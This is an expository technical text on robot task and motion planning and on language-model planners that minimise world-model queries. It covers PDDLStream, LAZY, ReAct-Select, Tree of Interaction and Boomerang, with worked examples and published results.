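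The motion planner looks for τ₁ and τ₂ only after that. Suppose the planner considers eight grasps and ten positions on the shelf, or 80 combinations. Inverse kinematics or a single collision check rejects 70 of them, because the arm can't reach or the mug would overlap the box. The other ten put the mug in the gap behind the box, which no path reaches, so the motion planner runs until its 5-second time limit on each one. The ten attempts take 50 seconds, which at 0.1 milliseconds per collision check could include up to half a million checks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues would count all of this as one query, "place the mug on the shelf".

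The planner now has to backtrack. It can give the motion planner more time, sample more positions or grasps, or give up on the skeleton. Here only a new skeleton helps, one that moves the box to the counter and then puts the mug on the shelf. This skeleton has eight steps and twelve unknowns, and the box's new position must not get in the way of the mug.

### Which choices to make first

Task and motion planners differ mainly in whether they choose actions or continuous values first. Garrett and colleagues divide them into three families in their survey.

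*Sequencing-first* planners find a whole skeleton, then try to refine it. The robot Shakey worked this way around 1970, but it had no way to try another plan when the motions were impossible. Its method was sound only if every symbolic plan had a feasible refinement, a condition called the *downward refinement property*. The pot and mug examples both violate this condition. When refinement fails, modern sequencing-first planners return to the symbolic search to find a different skeleton. This is efficient when symbolic search is fast and geometric checks are slow, which is also why LazySP postpones its edge evaluations.

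*Satisfaction-first* planners sample grasps, poses and motions in advance, then search for a sequence that uses them. If none exists, they sample more. This works well when sampling is fast, when each symbolic search adds noticeable overhead, or when most samples fail an important constraint, in which case a sequencing-first planner would keep proposing skeletons that it cannot refine.

*Interleaved* planners test geometry as they add actions. Some run a geometric test whenever the symbolic search considers an action. Others test a partial skeleton and, if it is infeasible, drop every continuation of it. These planners often leave motion planning out of the test because it is the slowest check and would seldom rule anything out, since a path usually exists when the end configurations are feasible.

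Recent papers still use this division. *Factored Task and Motion Planning with Combined Optimization, Sampling and Learning* (2024) calls the families discrete-first, continuous-first and interleaved. *Simulation-based planning of Motion Sequences for Automated Procedure Optimization* (2025) applies the division to robots in assembly cells.

### PDDLStream

Symbolic planners usually read problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which requires a finite list of objects, but a shelf has infinitely many positions for a mug. *PDDLStream* (Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2018) handles such continuous choices with *streams*. A stream is a sampling procedure with a declaration of the facts that hold for any value it returns. When a run returns a new value, PDDLStream adds the declared facts about it to the symbolic problem. The symbolic planner uses these facts without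 access to the geometry behind them.

| Stream | Input | Output | Certified fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| grasps | object | grasp | The grasp is valid for the object |
| poses | object, surface | pose | The object rests stably on the surface at this pose |
| ik | object, pose, grasp | configuration | The arm can hold the object at this pose with this grasp |
| motion | two configurations | path | The path joins them without hitting fixed surroundings |
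| cfree | path, object, pose | none | The path does not hit the object at this pose |

The motion stream ignores movable objects when it plans a path, and cfree then tests the path for collisions with each of them. With these streams, a box on the shelf that blocks the path causes a failed collision test rather than a motion planner timeout.

The simplest PDDLStream algorithm, called Incremental, is satisfaction-first. It runs every stream it can, adds the results to the symbolic problem and looks for a plan. Most of the samples have nothing to do with the goal. The other algorithms are *optimistic*, and the paper cites Dellin and Srinivasa's work on LazySP for the principle behind them:

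1. For each stream that could run, create a placeholder for its output and assume that the certified facts hold.
2. Run an ordinary PDDL planner on the real and assumed facts to get a skeleton.
3. Trace back which streams would have to succeed for the skeleton to work.
4. Run those streams and replace the placeholders with real values.
5. If all succeed, return the plan. Otherwise keep the values found, postpone the streams that have just run, and repeat. When no skeleton remains, allow longer chains of streams and more samples from each.

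In the paper's example, a robot has to move one block to a new region. The planner creates placeholders for 13 stream calls: one grasp, one pose, two configurations and nine motions. The skeleton it finds needs the grasp, the pose, both configurations and two of the motions, so it makes six calls, two of them to the motion planner. The other seven motion calls never run.

### How stored samples slow the planner down

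PDDLStream keeps every value it samples, because a grasp that failed in one skeleton may work in another. As these values accumulate, they can slow the symbolic planner. The example has nine possible motions because a motion could start at any of the three configurations and end at any of them. Ten more configurations would raise the number of possible motions to 169.

Khodeir, Agro and Shkurti (2021), in *Learning to Search in Task and Motion Planning with Streams*, measured the effect on Adaptive, the best-performing PDDLStream algorithm, which adds placeholders level by level, whether or not they are relevant to the goal. Planning time rose quickly when the experimenters put extra objects on a separate table, even though the robot never had to touch them. Within 90 seconds, Adaptive solved 93% of stacking problems with towers of four blocks and none with towers of five or six. Most of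 the growth in planning time came from the symbolic search. Lazy sampling had reduced the query time in the cost equation, but search overhead had taken its place.

INFORMED, the paper's own algorithm, trains a neural network to estimate which placeholders a plan will need and adds the most relevant first. After training on towers of at most four blocks, it solved 72% of the five-block problems and 57% of the six-block ones. On cluttered tables, most objects are in the way, so ignoring irrelevant ones helps less. INFORMED solved 54 of 100 of these problems, as many as Adaptive, though its successful runs took 12 seconds on average instead of 31.

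### Why a failed refinement is hard to interpret

A failed refinement may mean that the skeleton is impossible, or that the planner has not sampled enough. Suppose 1% of the combinations of grasp and position would work for a skeleton. The probability that 100 random attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the planner needs 299 attempts to bring that probability below 5%. If the skeleton was equally likely at the start to be impossible or to have this 1% success rate, there is still a 27% chance after 100 failures that it is feasible.

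The PDDLStream paper proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists when streams can run arbitrary programs. Its algorithms, like sampling-based motion planners, can run forever if there is no plan.

Two of the paper's test problems show why this matters. In one, a robot packs blocks into a small region. The first skeleton is always right, but most samples lead to collisions, so the planner should keep sampling. In the other, a red block obstructs every grasp of the nearer blue block. The first skeleton never works, so more sampling wastes time. To allow for both cases, Adaptive keeps old skeletons in a queue and spends equal time sampling values for them and searching for new ones. On the packing problems, with three to five blocks and a two-minute limit, it did better than the other three PDDLStream algorithms.

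Even when the skeleton is definitely at fault, the action that fails may not be the one to change. *Combining task and motion planning* (Lagriffoul and Andres, 2015) describes a robot that has to stack blocks a, b, c and d at any of several locations. It starts the stack at a location p₁ under a fixed obstacle. It places the first three blocks without trouble, but the gripper hits the obstacle while placing d. The mistake was to put a at p₁. A planner that learns only that "place d on c" failed may move other blocks or change the order of actions, and run into the same obstacle each time.

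They call the search for the real cause *culprit detection*. A complete search would test every subset of the actions, up to 2^N for a plan with N actions, or more than a billion for 30 actions. Testing each subset can involve sampling grasps and positions. Their system therefore uses a series of approximate tests. It first calculates a bounding box for every position an object could occupy, then tests selected groups of actions that depend on each other geometrically, and only then attempts a full refinement with motion planning.

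When a test fails, the system gives the symbolic planner a logical rule. For the pile, the rule forbids having a at p₁, b on a, c on b and d on c at the same time. The goal requires the last three, so the symbolic planner infers that a must go elsewhere and discards every plan that starts the pile at p₁. In general, the fewer conditions a rule contains, the more skeletons it eliminates.

The early tests save a lot of time. For a 30-action plan, calculating the boxes and checking their consistency took 3 to 7 seconds, and testing them for collisions took less than 0.2 seconds. A full refinement took 45 seconds when it succeeded and a minute when it failed. In a stacking experiment with three to ten blocks, the system solved 91.7% of 96 runs. It needed four or five failures to establish that no pile on the table could be higher than two blocks.

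The explanations have limits. If the motion planner can't find a path, the system can't identify the object responsible. It can only forbid plans that begin with the same actions, so the same failure may recur in a plan that orders the actions differently. The infeasibility tests by Rath and colleagues could supply the missing explanation, but only for arms with few joints. The collision tests also check only a finite sample of positions, so a rule may forbid a plan that would have worked.

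### LAZY

Khodeir, Sonwane and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-Guided Lazy Search with Feedback for Task and Motion Planning*, use failures as statistical evidence instead of trying to explain each one. Their algorithm, LAZY, solves PDDLStream problems with a single search over skeletons:

1. Search for a skeleton that reaches the goal, without running any stream.
2. Refine the skeleton by running its streams in order, and count the attempts and successes of each. At a dead end, go back to the first action and sample again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
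3. If every parameter has a value, return the plan.
4. Otherwise, use the counts to lower the priority of actions that failed, and go back to step 1.

The search creates a placeholder only when an action under consideration needs it, so irrelevant placeholders don't pile up in advance.

From the counts, LAZY estimates how feasible an action a is in state s:

**φ(a | s) = minimum over the action's streams of (successes + 1) / (attempts + 1).**

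An action that LAZY has never tried has φ = 1, the same optimistic assumption that LazySP makes about unchecked edges. Each failure lowers the estimate, but never to zero. φ is the minimum of the ratios for the action's steps, so it reflects the step with the lowest estimated chance of success. Suppose that in 20 attempts to place the mug, the pose stream always succeeds, inverse kinematics succeeds 12 times, and the collision test against the box fails all 12 times it runs. The three ratios are 21/21, 13/21 and 1/13, so φ is 1/13, or about 0.08.

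LAZY shares the counts between skeletons when a value comes from the same sequence of streams. If inverse kinematics often fails for the mug on the shelf, those failures count against every skeleton that puts the mug there. If a skeleton moves the box to the counter, the counts for the mug's collision test against the box start over, because results from the box's original position no longer apply.

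The feedback then has to influence the search. In the main version, a *policy* π gives each available action a probability of being the right next step. LAZY multiplies these probabilities along a partial skeleton and divides the number of actions d by the product:

**priority = d / π.**

The search expands the partial skeleton with the lowest value first, which favors short sequences of likely actions. After a failed refinement, LAZY multiplies each action's probability by its φ, then rescales so that each state's probabilities again add up to 1.

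Suppose the policy gives "pick up the mug" a probability of 0.6 and "pick up the box" 0.4. Once the robot holds the mug, "place it on the shelf" has probability 0.8 and "put it back" 0.2. Counting only picks and places, the direct skeleton has two steps, and its priority value is 2 / (0.6 × 0.8) = 4.2. The skeleton that moves the box first has four steps. If each step after the first has probability 0.9, its value is 4 / (0.4 × 0.9³) = 13.7. LAZY tries the skeleton with the lower value first, so it starts with the direct one. After 12 failed collision tests, φ for placing the mug is 1/13. The rescaled probability of that step drops from 0.8 to 0.24, which raises the direct skeleton's value to 14.2. This is higher than 13.7, so LAZY now tries the skeleton that moves the box first.

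The rescaling compares an action only with the alternatives in the same state, so an action with no alternatives keeps a probability of 1 however often it fails. LAZY can also run without a policy, using A* and a generic distance heuristic. Each action then has a cost of 1/φ, which rises with failures even when the action has no alternatives. For example, 12 failures raise the cost of placing the mug from 1 to 13.

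Neither version does culprit detection in Lagriffoul and Andres's sense. If a grasp from above leaves no room under the next shelf, the failures lower the score of placing the mug, even though the grasp caused them. LAZY relies on sampling a different grasp in a later round.

#### The test

Khodeir and colleagues tested LAZY on five types of problem with a simulated seven-joint arm. In "random" problems, the robot stacks or rearranges blocks among taller blocks that may be in the way. "Clutter" problems have twice as many tall blocks. In "stacking" problems, the robot builds specified towers. In "sorting" problems, it moves coloured blocks to matching tables and returns any tall blocks it had to move. "Distractors" problems add irrelevant objects on a separate table.

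Each type had 100 held-out problems, with a 90-second limit per problem. The policy was a neural network trained to imitate plans that LAZY found with the generic heuristic. It trained on 100 easier problems of each type except distractors, for which it had no training problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over five runs. The learned-policy column shows results for a *beam search* of width 1, which keeps only the best partial skeleton at each step.

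| Problem type | Adaptive PDDLStream | LAZY, generic heuristic | LAZY, learned policy | Policy only | Search only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.0 | 91.8 | 99.0 | 83.8 | 29.0 |
| Clutter | 55.4 | 61.0 | 90.8 | 43.4 | 24.2 |
| Stacking | 61.4 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 76.2 | 45.0 |
| Sorting | 77.2 | 68.0 | 97.2 | 51.4 | 12.0 |
| Distractors | 86.2 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 32.4 |
| Mean | 70.4 | 81.7 | 95.7 | 70.7 | 28.5 |

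Even without learning, LAZY beat Adaptive on four of the five types. It lost on sorting, where the many objects and goals slowed each step of its search, while Adaptive used a highly optimised symbolic planner.

The policy-only version takes the policy's top-ranked skeleton and spends all its time trying to refine it. A beam of width 1 also follows the policy's top choice at each step, so both versions should start with the same skeleton. The difference between their results therefore fairly measures how much it helps to revise the skeleton after failures. It is largest where objects obstruct each other, at 47 percentage points in clutter and 46 in sorting, and almost zero with distractors.

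The search-only version keeps the feedback but has no policy. It solved only 28.5% of problems, far fewer than LAZY with the generic heuristic, so feedback helps little without a policy to suggest good skeletons. A good enough policy makes a broad search unnecessary. Widening the beam from 1 to 10 reduced the score on sorting from 97.2% to 78.4%, though it helped slightly on stacking.

### Predicting feasibility before calling the motion planner

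LAZY has to fail several times before it lowers an action's priority. A network trained on many similar scenes could predict the failure and save the motion-planning calls. In *Deep Visual Reasoning*, Driess, Ha and Toussaint (2020) trained a network to predict promising action sequences from an image of the initial scene. In a companion paper, *Deep Visual Heuristics* (2020), Driess and colleagues used learning to predict whether the optimisation problem behind a manipulation plan has a solution. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2022) studied neural feasibility checks for TAMP in *Accelerating Integrated Task and Motion Planning with Neural Feasibility Checking*. *Learning Feasibility of Factored Nonlinear Programs in Robotic Manipulation Planning* (2022) addresses feasibility prediction for problems that express a plan's constraints as equations and inequalities.

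Wrongly rejecting an action can do more harm than wrongly accepting one. If the network wrongly accepts an action, the planner makes one slow query that it would have made without the network. If the network wrongly rejects an action, the planner may lose the only solution. A network that wrongly rejects 2% of feasible actions, independently of each other, would reject at least one step of a correct five-action plan about 10% of the time. In the mug example, the network might save most of the 50 seconds spent on the gap behind the box, but if it also rejects picking up the box, further search will not find the plan.

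One remedy is to fall back on the full search. *Spatial Reasoning via Deep Vision Models for Robotic Sequential Manipulation* (2023) uses a classifier to score how relevant each object is to the goal. The planner first looks for a solution that moves only the relevant objects, and if it finds none, it searches again with all of them. If the classifier wrongly rejects an object that has to move, the planner wastes time on the first search but can still find a solution in the second.

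That time can be long if the planner has to repeat the search often. PLOI, an earlier method that Khodeir, Agro and Shkurti compared with INFORMED, removes objects that score below a threshold and lowers the threshold each time planning fails. PLOI solved all 100 of their distractor problems, while Adaptive solved 77, but it solved only 49 of the cluttered problems, while Adaptive solved 54. In clutter the robot needs most of the objects, so PLOI may have to call the planner several times before it has included them all.

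Another remedy is to use predictions only for ranking. INFORMED does this with its placeholders, so a low score delays a placeholder without removing it. Its training also penalises the network more for scoring something a plan needs low than for scoring something irrelevant high.

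## Query count as the objective of a language-model planner

INFORMED and LAZY's learned policy both needed training on problems like the ones they would later solve. Without such training, a language model can guess that a robot must open a cupboard before putting a mug inside, and it can use an error message to revise its next guess. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues build a planning problem around these abilities, in which the aim is to reach a confirmed plan with as few world-model queries as possible.

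### The formal problem

Queries and responses have the same form as before, now numbered by step. At step k, the planner sends qₖ = (sₖ, aₖ) and receives rₖ = (s′ₖ, eₖ). It keeps a history of both:

**Hₖ = {q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, …, qₖ₋₁, rₖ₋₁}.**

The planner also has a description φ of the problem in ordinary language, which covers details such as the objects and the format for writing an action. (This φ is unrelated to LAZY's feasibility estimate.) A *policy* π(qₖ | φ, Hₖ) assigns a probability to each possible next query. Here the policy is a language model that reads φ and Hₖ in its prompt and writes the next query. Planning ends when confirmed actions in the history form a path from start to goal. The best policy minimizes the expected number of queries, K, needed to reach that point.

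The plan has to be confirmed, because otherwise the best planner would make no queries and return a language model's first plan unchecked. The five-action mug plan therefore needs at least five queries, one for each action. A policy can save queries only on actions that don't end up in the plan, by trying fewer of them or learning more from each.

### What a query is worth

Planning is a sequential decision problem because each response changes what the planner knows when it chooses the next query. For edge selection, Bhardwaj and colleagues give a reward of −1 for every check until the planner has a confirmed path, so the policy with the highest expected reward makes the fewest checks on average. In one test graph with six edges, one edge was blocked 70% of the time, and a second edge was blocked whenever the first was. A selector that learned this pattern needed 3.85 checks on average,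 compared with 4.54 for the forward selector.

A failed query is more useful if the response explains why the plan failed. Suppose 16 plans are equally plausible and only one works. A planner that tries them one at a time and learns only whether each one passes will test 8.5 plans on average. If each response instead includes an explanation that rules out half of the remaining plans, four responses leave one plan to confirm.

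*IMWM* (2026), a paper on planning with learned world models, includes a lemma about queries that return only success or failure. Until the first success, every response is the same, so feedback can't guide the planner, and its random draws alone determine which queries it makes. It succeeds only if one of its initial guesses works.

Doctors choosing diagnostic tests and scientists designing experiments face the same kind of problem. *Near-Optimal Edge Evaluation in Explicit Generalized Binomial Graphs* (2017) reports that computing the ideal measure of a test's value is NP^PP-complete, which is believed to be much harder than NP. Planners therefore have to approximate it. The method in *Bayesian Active Edge Evaluation on Expensive Graphs* (2017) samples many environments in advance and computes a decision tree of checks from them. A language model would have to judge a test's value approximately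 from what it has read.

### What a language model could contribute

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues expect a language model's prior knowledge to make some plans far more plausible than others before the first query. With ten actions available at each of five steps, the mug task has 100,000 possible sequences. Most make no sense given ordinary knowledge of kitchens, so a language model might have the right one among its first few guesses.

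A language model can also revise its guesses after feedback without retraining, because the history is part of its prompt. In the earlier example, LAZY switched to moving the box only after 12 failed collision tests. A language model could switch after one response if the error message named the box.

A language model can write long sequences of actions, so it can propose the whole plans that lazy search needs. Boomerang uses the language model this way. Tree of Interaction, the other planner Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues propose, instead uses it to suggest actions and rank states inside a conventional search.

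### ReAct and ReAct-Select

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is the simplest way to turn a language model into a query policy. The model alternated between written thoughts and actions while it answered questions or played text games. A thought changes nothing in the environment, so it uses no queries. The policy has the form π(aₖ | φ, Hₖ, sₖ), where sₖ is the state that resulted from the last query, so it chooses the action but not the state.

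ReAct-Select, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues derive from ReAct, chooses both the state to continue from and the action to take there. Suppose the planner opens the cupboard door, picks up the mug, tries to place it and learns that the box is in the way. With ReAct, the gripper still holds the mug, so the planner has to put it back before picking up the box, and it finishes after eight queries. ReAct-Select can return directly to the state with the door open and the gripper empty, and finishes after seven. It saves more queries when the planner has gone further down a wrong path. If an action is irreversible, such as pushing a crate into a corner, ReAct may be unable to return to an earlier state.

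This freedom gives the planner more state-action pairs to choose from. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give the number of pairs as |S| × |A|, the number of states times the number of actions. Eight labelled blocks can stand on a table in 394,353 arrangements, not counting those with a block in the gripper. But the planner can choose from all |S| × |A| pairs only if it may query any state. ReAct-Select returns to states it has already visited, and there are at most 20 of these after 19 queries. If each state has ten actions, ReAct-Select has at most 200 pairs to choose from, while ReAct has ten.

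In *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation*, Yin, Hao and colleagues (2021) distinguish *random access*, where a planner can query any state, from *local access*, where it can query only states it has visited. They prefer local access because it is realistic. A planner that makes up a state for a robot arm by picking values for every position and velocity will often produce objects that pass through each other, whereas any simulator that can save and restore its state supports local access. However, the restriction increases the number of queries. LazySP can check the last edge of a path first because its roadmap specifies where that edge begins, but a planner with local access can't test whether a mug fits on a shelf until it has reached a state where the robot is holding the mug.

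#### Why more freedom has not meant fewer queries

ReAct-Select can do everything ReAct can, so its best policy is at least as good. But Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo made little use of the freedom to choose among states. In a Blocksworld problem whose shortest plan has 12 steps, ReAct kept picking up a red block and putting it down again. ReAct-Select started by choosing the newest state, and as its history filled with the reasoning for that choice, it never chose an older one. They call this a *recency bias*. They illustrate it with an example and don't measure how often it occurs, but Yao and colleagues had already reported that ReAct often repeats its earlier thoughts and actions. The problem also appeared in a later model. *OdysseyArena* (2026) analyzed 47 failures by Gemini 3 Pro and found too little exploration in 38, poor use of a long history in 27 and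 repeated invalid actions in 13.

*Travel Back To Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the extra freedom directly by letting agents rewind to an earlier state. All the agents used the same small model, Qwen3-4B. The paper's own method, ReTRAIL, uses reinforcement learning to compare different continuations from the same state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt.

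| Benchmark | ReAct, no rewind | ReAct, rewind | ReTRAIL, no rewind | ReTRAIL, rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | 6.0 | 6.5 | 58.8 | 63.5 |
| Sokoban | 7.0 | 6.8 | 76.6 | 87.5 |
| ALFWorld | 40.0 | 41.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 10.2 | 9.4 | 56.7 | 62.0 |

The option to rewind made almost no difference to ReAct, but it helped the model that had trained with it.

A stronger model can benefit from rewinding without special training. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let GPT-5.4 choose an earlier checkpoint to return to in 82 software engineering tasks, which raised its success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. After each rewind, the system removes the failed branch from the prompt and leaves a short summary of its lessons. Success was 65.9% when the failed branch stayed in the prompt, and 51.2% without the summary, which is worse than never rewinding. ReAct-Select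 resembles the 65.9% version because it keeps its whole history, which suggests that much of ReAct-Select's trouble comes from a cluttered prompt, though the experiment measured success and not the number of queries.

Another remedy is to offer the model fewer states. The system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) first picks out the stretch of history where the mistake probably lies, removes known dead ends, and then has the model choose a checkpoint. The list of checkpoints also shows how many times the agent has already returned to each one without success.

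### Other things a planner could minimise

The number of queries is easy to confuse with other measures, such as the number of language-model calls. On Blocksworld, ReAct and Boomerang made similar numbers of queries, 13.1 and 12.2 on average, but ReAct called the language model 13.7 times and Boomerang 5.7 times. Counting *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process, ranks the methods differently again. The depth-first version of Tree of Interaction made 28.3 calls, but its prompts leave out the history, so it used only about 23,500 input tokens, compared with 38,200 for Boomerang and 51,300 for ReAct.

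A planner can make fewer world-model queries but more language-model calls. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), a language model served as the world model for a task with three blocks. Restricting the search to relevant actions reduced the number of simulations from more than 4 to 2.75, but language-model calls rose from 40 to 43.25. When an oracle supplied the relevant actions, calls fell to 15.75, so choosing those actions probably accounted for most of the calls. The experiments in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) give every method the same number of simulator steps and report calls, tokens and delays separately.

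A planner that makes few queries does not necessarily find the shortest plan. Guaranteeing the shortest plan takes extra queries, as it does for LazySP. In the mug example, ReAct's confirmed sequence has seven actions, including picking up the mug and putting it back. If the mug ends up exactly where it was, the planner can remove those two actions without another query, leaving the five-action plan.

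Making fewer queries doesn't always reduce waiting time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues expect their reduction in queries to save time when the world model is slow, but their experiments don't show this because the world models they used are quick to query.

A planner can't always return to an earlier state in a real-world trial. If a robot drops a mug in simulation, the simulator can restore the state before the drop, which is impossible in a real kitchen. ReAct could in principle run on a physical robot because it only moves forward from the current state, but ReAct-Select needs a simulator or some other way to restore an earlier state. Even in software, Zhuang and colleagues can restore only the files in the agent's workspace and can't undo a network request that the agent has already sent.

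### Where the count becomes unclear

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reuse stored responses, so if two proposed plans begin with the same three actions, the second uses queries only from its fourth action on. But retrying a randomised motion planner that timed out should count as a new query.

Different queries can also share work. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) describes a planner that re-encodes the same two inputs every round, so 30 rounds take 60 encodings. Storing the two results removes 96.7% of these encodings without changing the number of candidate plans the planner tests.

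A five-action plan that fails at its first action uses only one query if the world model stops there. If we counted proposed plans instead, it would count the same as a plan that fails at its last action. The early failure takes less time, but it provides no information about the other four actions.

Sending queries in batches can reduce a planner's waiting time, but it may increase the total number of queries needed. In *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed batches of action sequences to a neural world model, which returned a score for each sequence. Each sequence counts as one query here, although it contains several actions. On the Wall navigation task, Claude Opus 5 used 90 simulated sequences, in three rounds of 30, and succeeded every time. A conventional sampling optimiser used 9,000 and succeeded 95.8% of the time. With the same numbers of sequences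 on PointMaze, another navigation task, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 31.2% of the time and the optimiser 56.2%. If the 30 sequences in a round run in parallel, the planner waits for three rounds instead of 90 separate simulations, but no sequence can benefit from the results of others in its round.

The query count leaves out some of the information a planner receives. For example, the prompts for Tree of Interaction list every valid action in the current state. In Blocksworld, compiling that list takes a few logical tests. For a robot with ten candidate actions, it could take ten runs of a motion planner for each state before the first counted query.

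Queries can also differ greatly in the resources they use. The world model in *GATS* (2026) first looks for a matching rule, then consults statistics from past actions, and calls a language model only if both fail. A query count gives all three the same weight. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead assigns each tool use a price and limits total spending. For a robot, the corresponding aim would be to minimise the total resources its queries use, but the planner can only estimate that total in advance, because it can't predict which queries will time out.

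### Fewer queries but a longer wait

Two invented planners for the mug task show how much this matters. Planner A tends to try tight gaps. Planner B moves obstacles out of the way first, which takes more actions, and sometimes proposes an action whose preconditions are false. Each calls a language model four times, at an assumed 2 seconds per call.

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful queries, 0.45 s each | 5 | 11 |
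| Queries that time out, 5 s each | 3 | 0 |
| Queries rejected by a precondition, about 0 s each | 0 | 3 |
| **Total queries** | **8** | **14** |
| Time on queries | 17.3 s | 5.0 s |
| Time on language-model calls | 8 s | 8 s |
| **Total time** | **25.3 s** | **13.0 s** |

Planner B makes 75% more queries but finishes in about half the time. With a budget of ten queries, only planner A would count as successful. If planner B called the language model before every query, as ReAct does, its 14 calls would take 28 seconds and its total time would rise to 33 seconds, making it slower than planner A.

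## Ranking states or writing whole plans

In ReAct and ReAct-Select, the language model chooses one action at a time without a search algorithm to guide it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues propose two alternatives. In Tree of Interaction, a search algorithm keeps a tree of states, and the language model suggests actions and rates the resulting states (*heuristic use*). In Boomerang, the language model writes a whole action sequence from start to goal and revises it after each failure (*generative use*).

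### Tree of Interaction

Tree of Interaction builds on *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a method for reasoning problems. *Tree of Thoughts* tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each step is one equation, such as 13 − 9 = 4. The model proposed several possible next equations, then rated the chance of making 24 from the numbers left after each one as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". A breadth-first search kept the best five candidates at every step. GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 hard games this way, compared with 45% when the search kept only one candidate and 4% when the model wrote a single chain of reasoning.

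Nothing outside the language model checks these steps, so an extra branch adds only language-model calls. The breadth-first trees were also at most three steps deep. Tree of Interaction keeps the proposals and the three ratings, but it gets each new state from the world model, so every branch now takes a query. The breadth-first version works like this:

1. For each state in the *beam* (the set of states the search is keeping), the language model picks k actions from a list of valid ones.
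2. The planner queries the world model about each action. If one reaches the goal, it returns the path.
3. The language model rates each new state as sure, maybe or impossible.
4. The planner keeps the b best states, chosen from the new states and the old beam, and goes back to step 1.

The depth-first version expands one state at a time. It takes a state from its queue, queries k actions, and adds the resulting states rated above a threshold. When a branch produces no acceptable states, the search returns to a state it added earlier. The experiments used k = 2 in both versions and b = 2 in the breadth-first version.

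The table shows a plausible breadth-first run on the mug task, starting with the door shut, the mug on the counter and the box on the shelf.

| Level | State expanded | Actions queried | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Open door; pick up mug | 2 |
| 2 | Door open | Pick up mug; pick up box | 4 |
| 2 | Door shut, holding mug | Put mug back; put mug at end of counter | 6 |
| 3 | Door open, holding mug | Put mug back; put mug at end of counter | 8 |
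| 3 | Door open, holding box | Put box on counter; put box back | 10 |
| 4 | Door open, box on counter | Pick up mug; pick up box | 12 |
| 4 | Door open, mug at end of counter | Pick up mug; pick up box | 14 |
| 5 | Box on counter, holding mug | **Place mug on shelf**; put mug back | 16 |

The planner finds the five-action plan after 16 queries, or 18 if it expands the other state in the beam first at level 5. It calls the language model 22 times, 8 to propose actions and 14 to rate states. It never tries to place the mug on the blocked shelf, because that action isn't in the list of valid actions.

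The depth-first version needs ten queries if it always continues from the right state. If it picks up the mug before the box, it can put the mug at the end of the counter and carry on from there. It then needs 14 queries, and its plan has two unnecessary actions.

### Boomerang

Boomerang repeats a loop in which the language model does most of the searching in its own text:

1. The language model writes a complete plan from the initial state.
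2. The world model runs the plan until the first error or the last action. The planner reuses stored responses for any queries it has already made.
3. If the plan reaches the goal, the planner returns it.
4. Otherwise, the planner adds the partial trajectory and the error message to the prompt. The language model then writes a new plan, again from the initial state.

Before each plan, the model writes down what it has learned about the environment's rules and a strategy for reaching the goal. After an error, the prompt tells it to consider which earlier actions were responsible. This is an informal version of Lagriffoul and Andres's culprit detection, with no guarantee that the model identifies the action at fault.

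In the mug task, Boomerang's prompt lists valid actions only for the starting state, so the model may not identify the box as a problem until a plan fails.

| Plan | Action | Response | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open door | Confirmed | 1 |
| 1 | Pick up mug | Confirmed | 2 |
| 1 | Place mug on shelf | Error: the box is in the way | 3 |
| 2 | Open door | Confirmed (stored) | 3 |
| 2 | Pick up box | Confirmed | 4 |
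| 2 | Put box on counter | Confirmed | 5 |
| 2 | Pick up mug | Confirmed | 6 |
| 2 | Place mug on shelf | Confirmed | 7 |

Picking up the mug in the second plan takes a new query because the box has moved, so the state is different. Boomerang makes seven world-model queries in total, the same as ReAct-Select, but calls the language model only twice.

Starting again from the initial state also saves a query here. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) instead uses a replanning prompt that has the model continue from the failed step. In the mug example, the robot would first have to put the mug down, which would raise the total to eight queries. A robot already acting in a real kitchen has to plan this way.

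A plan can also fail when all its actions are valid. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues show GPT-4 Turbo's first plan for a problem with eight blocks, in which block a has to end up on g, e on a, and h on e. All eight actions are valid, but the plan never moves a, so the planner uses eight queries without reaching the goal. The shortest correct plan has ten actions. If the next attempt is a correct ten-action plan with the same first four actions, it needs six new queries, for a total of 14.

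For the same problem, the paper also shows the model's first two proposals in Tree of Interaction, which were to pick up block a and to lift block d off block g. Picking up block a doesn't help yet, because d is still on top of g and the robot can hold only one block. The model still rated the resulting state "maybe", which doesn't rule it out.

### What 20 queries can buy

The experiments allowed 20 queries per problem. With k = 2 and b = 2, breadth-first Tree of Interaction spends two queries on the first level and four on each later one. To complete d levels, it needs

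**k + (d − 1) × b × k queries.**

Five levels take 18 queries. The remaining two can expand only one state at the sixth level, so the planner finds a six-step plan only if it expands the right state first. The depth-first version needs k × d queries if it never has to backtrack, so it can reach a depth of ten. Boomerang needs d queries if its first plan is correct.

| Steps in the plan | Boomerang, correct first plan | Depth-first, no wrong turns | Breadth-first, right states kept |
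|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 16–18 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 20–22 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 36–38 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 44–46 |

These counts hold if every expanded state is new and has at least two valid actions. In that case, neither version of Tree of Interaction can solve a 12-step problem within the budget, however good the language model's ratings are. Boomerang can solve it with eight queries left for failed plans.

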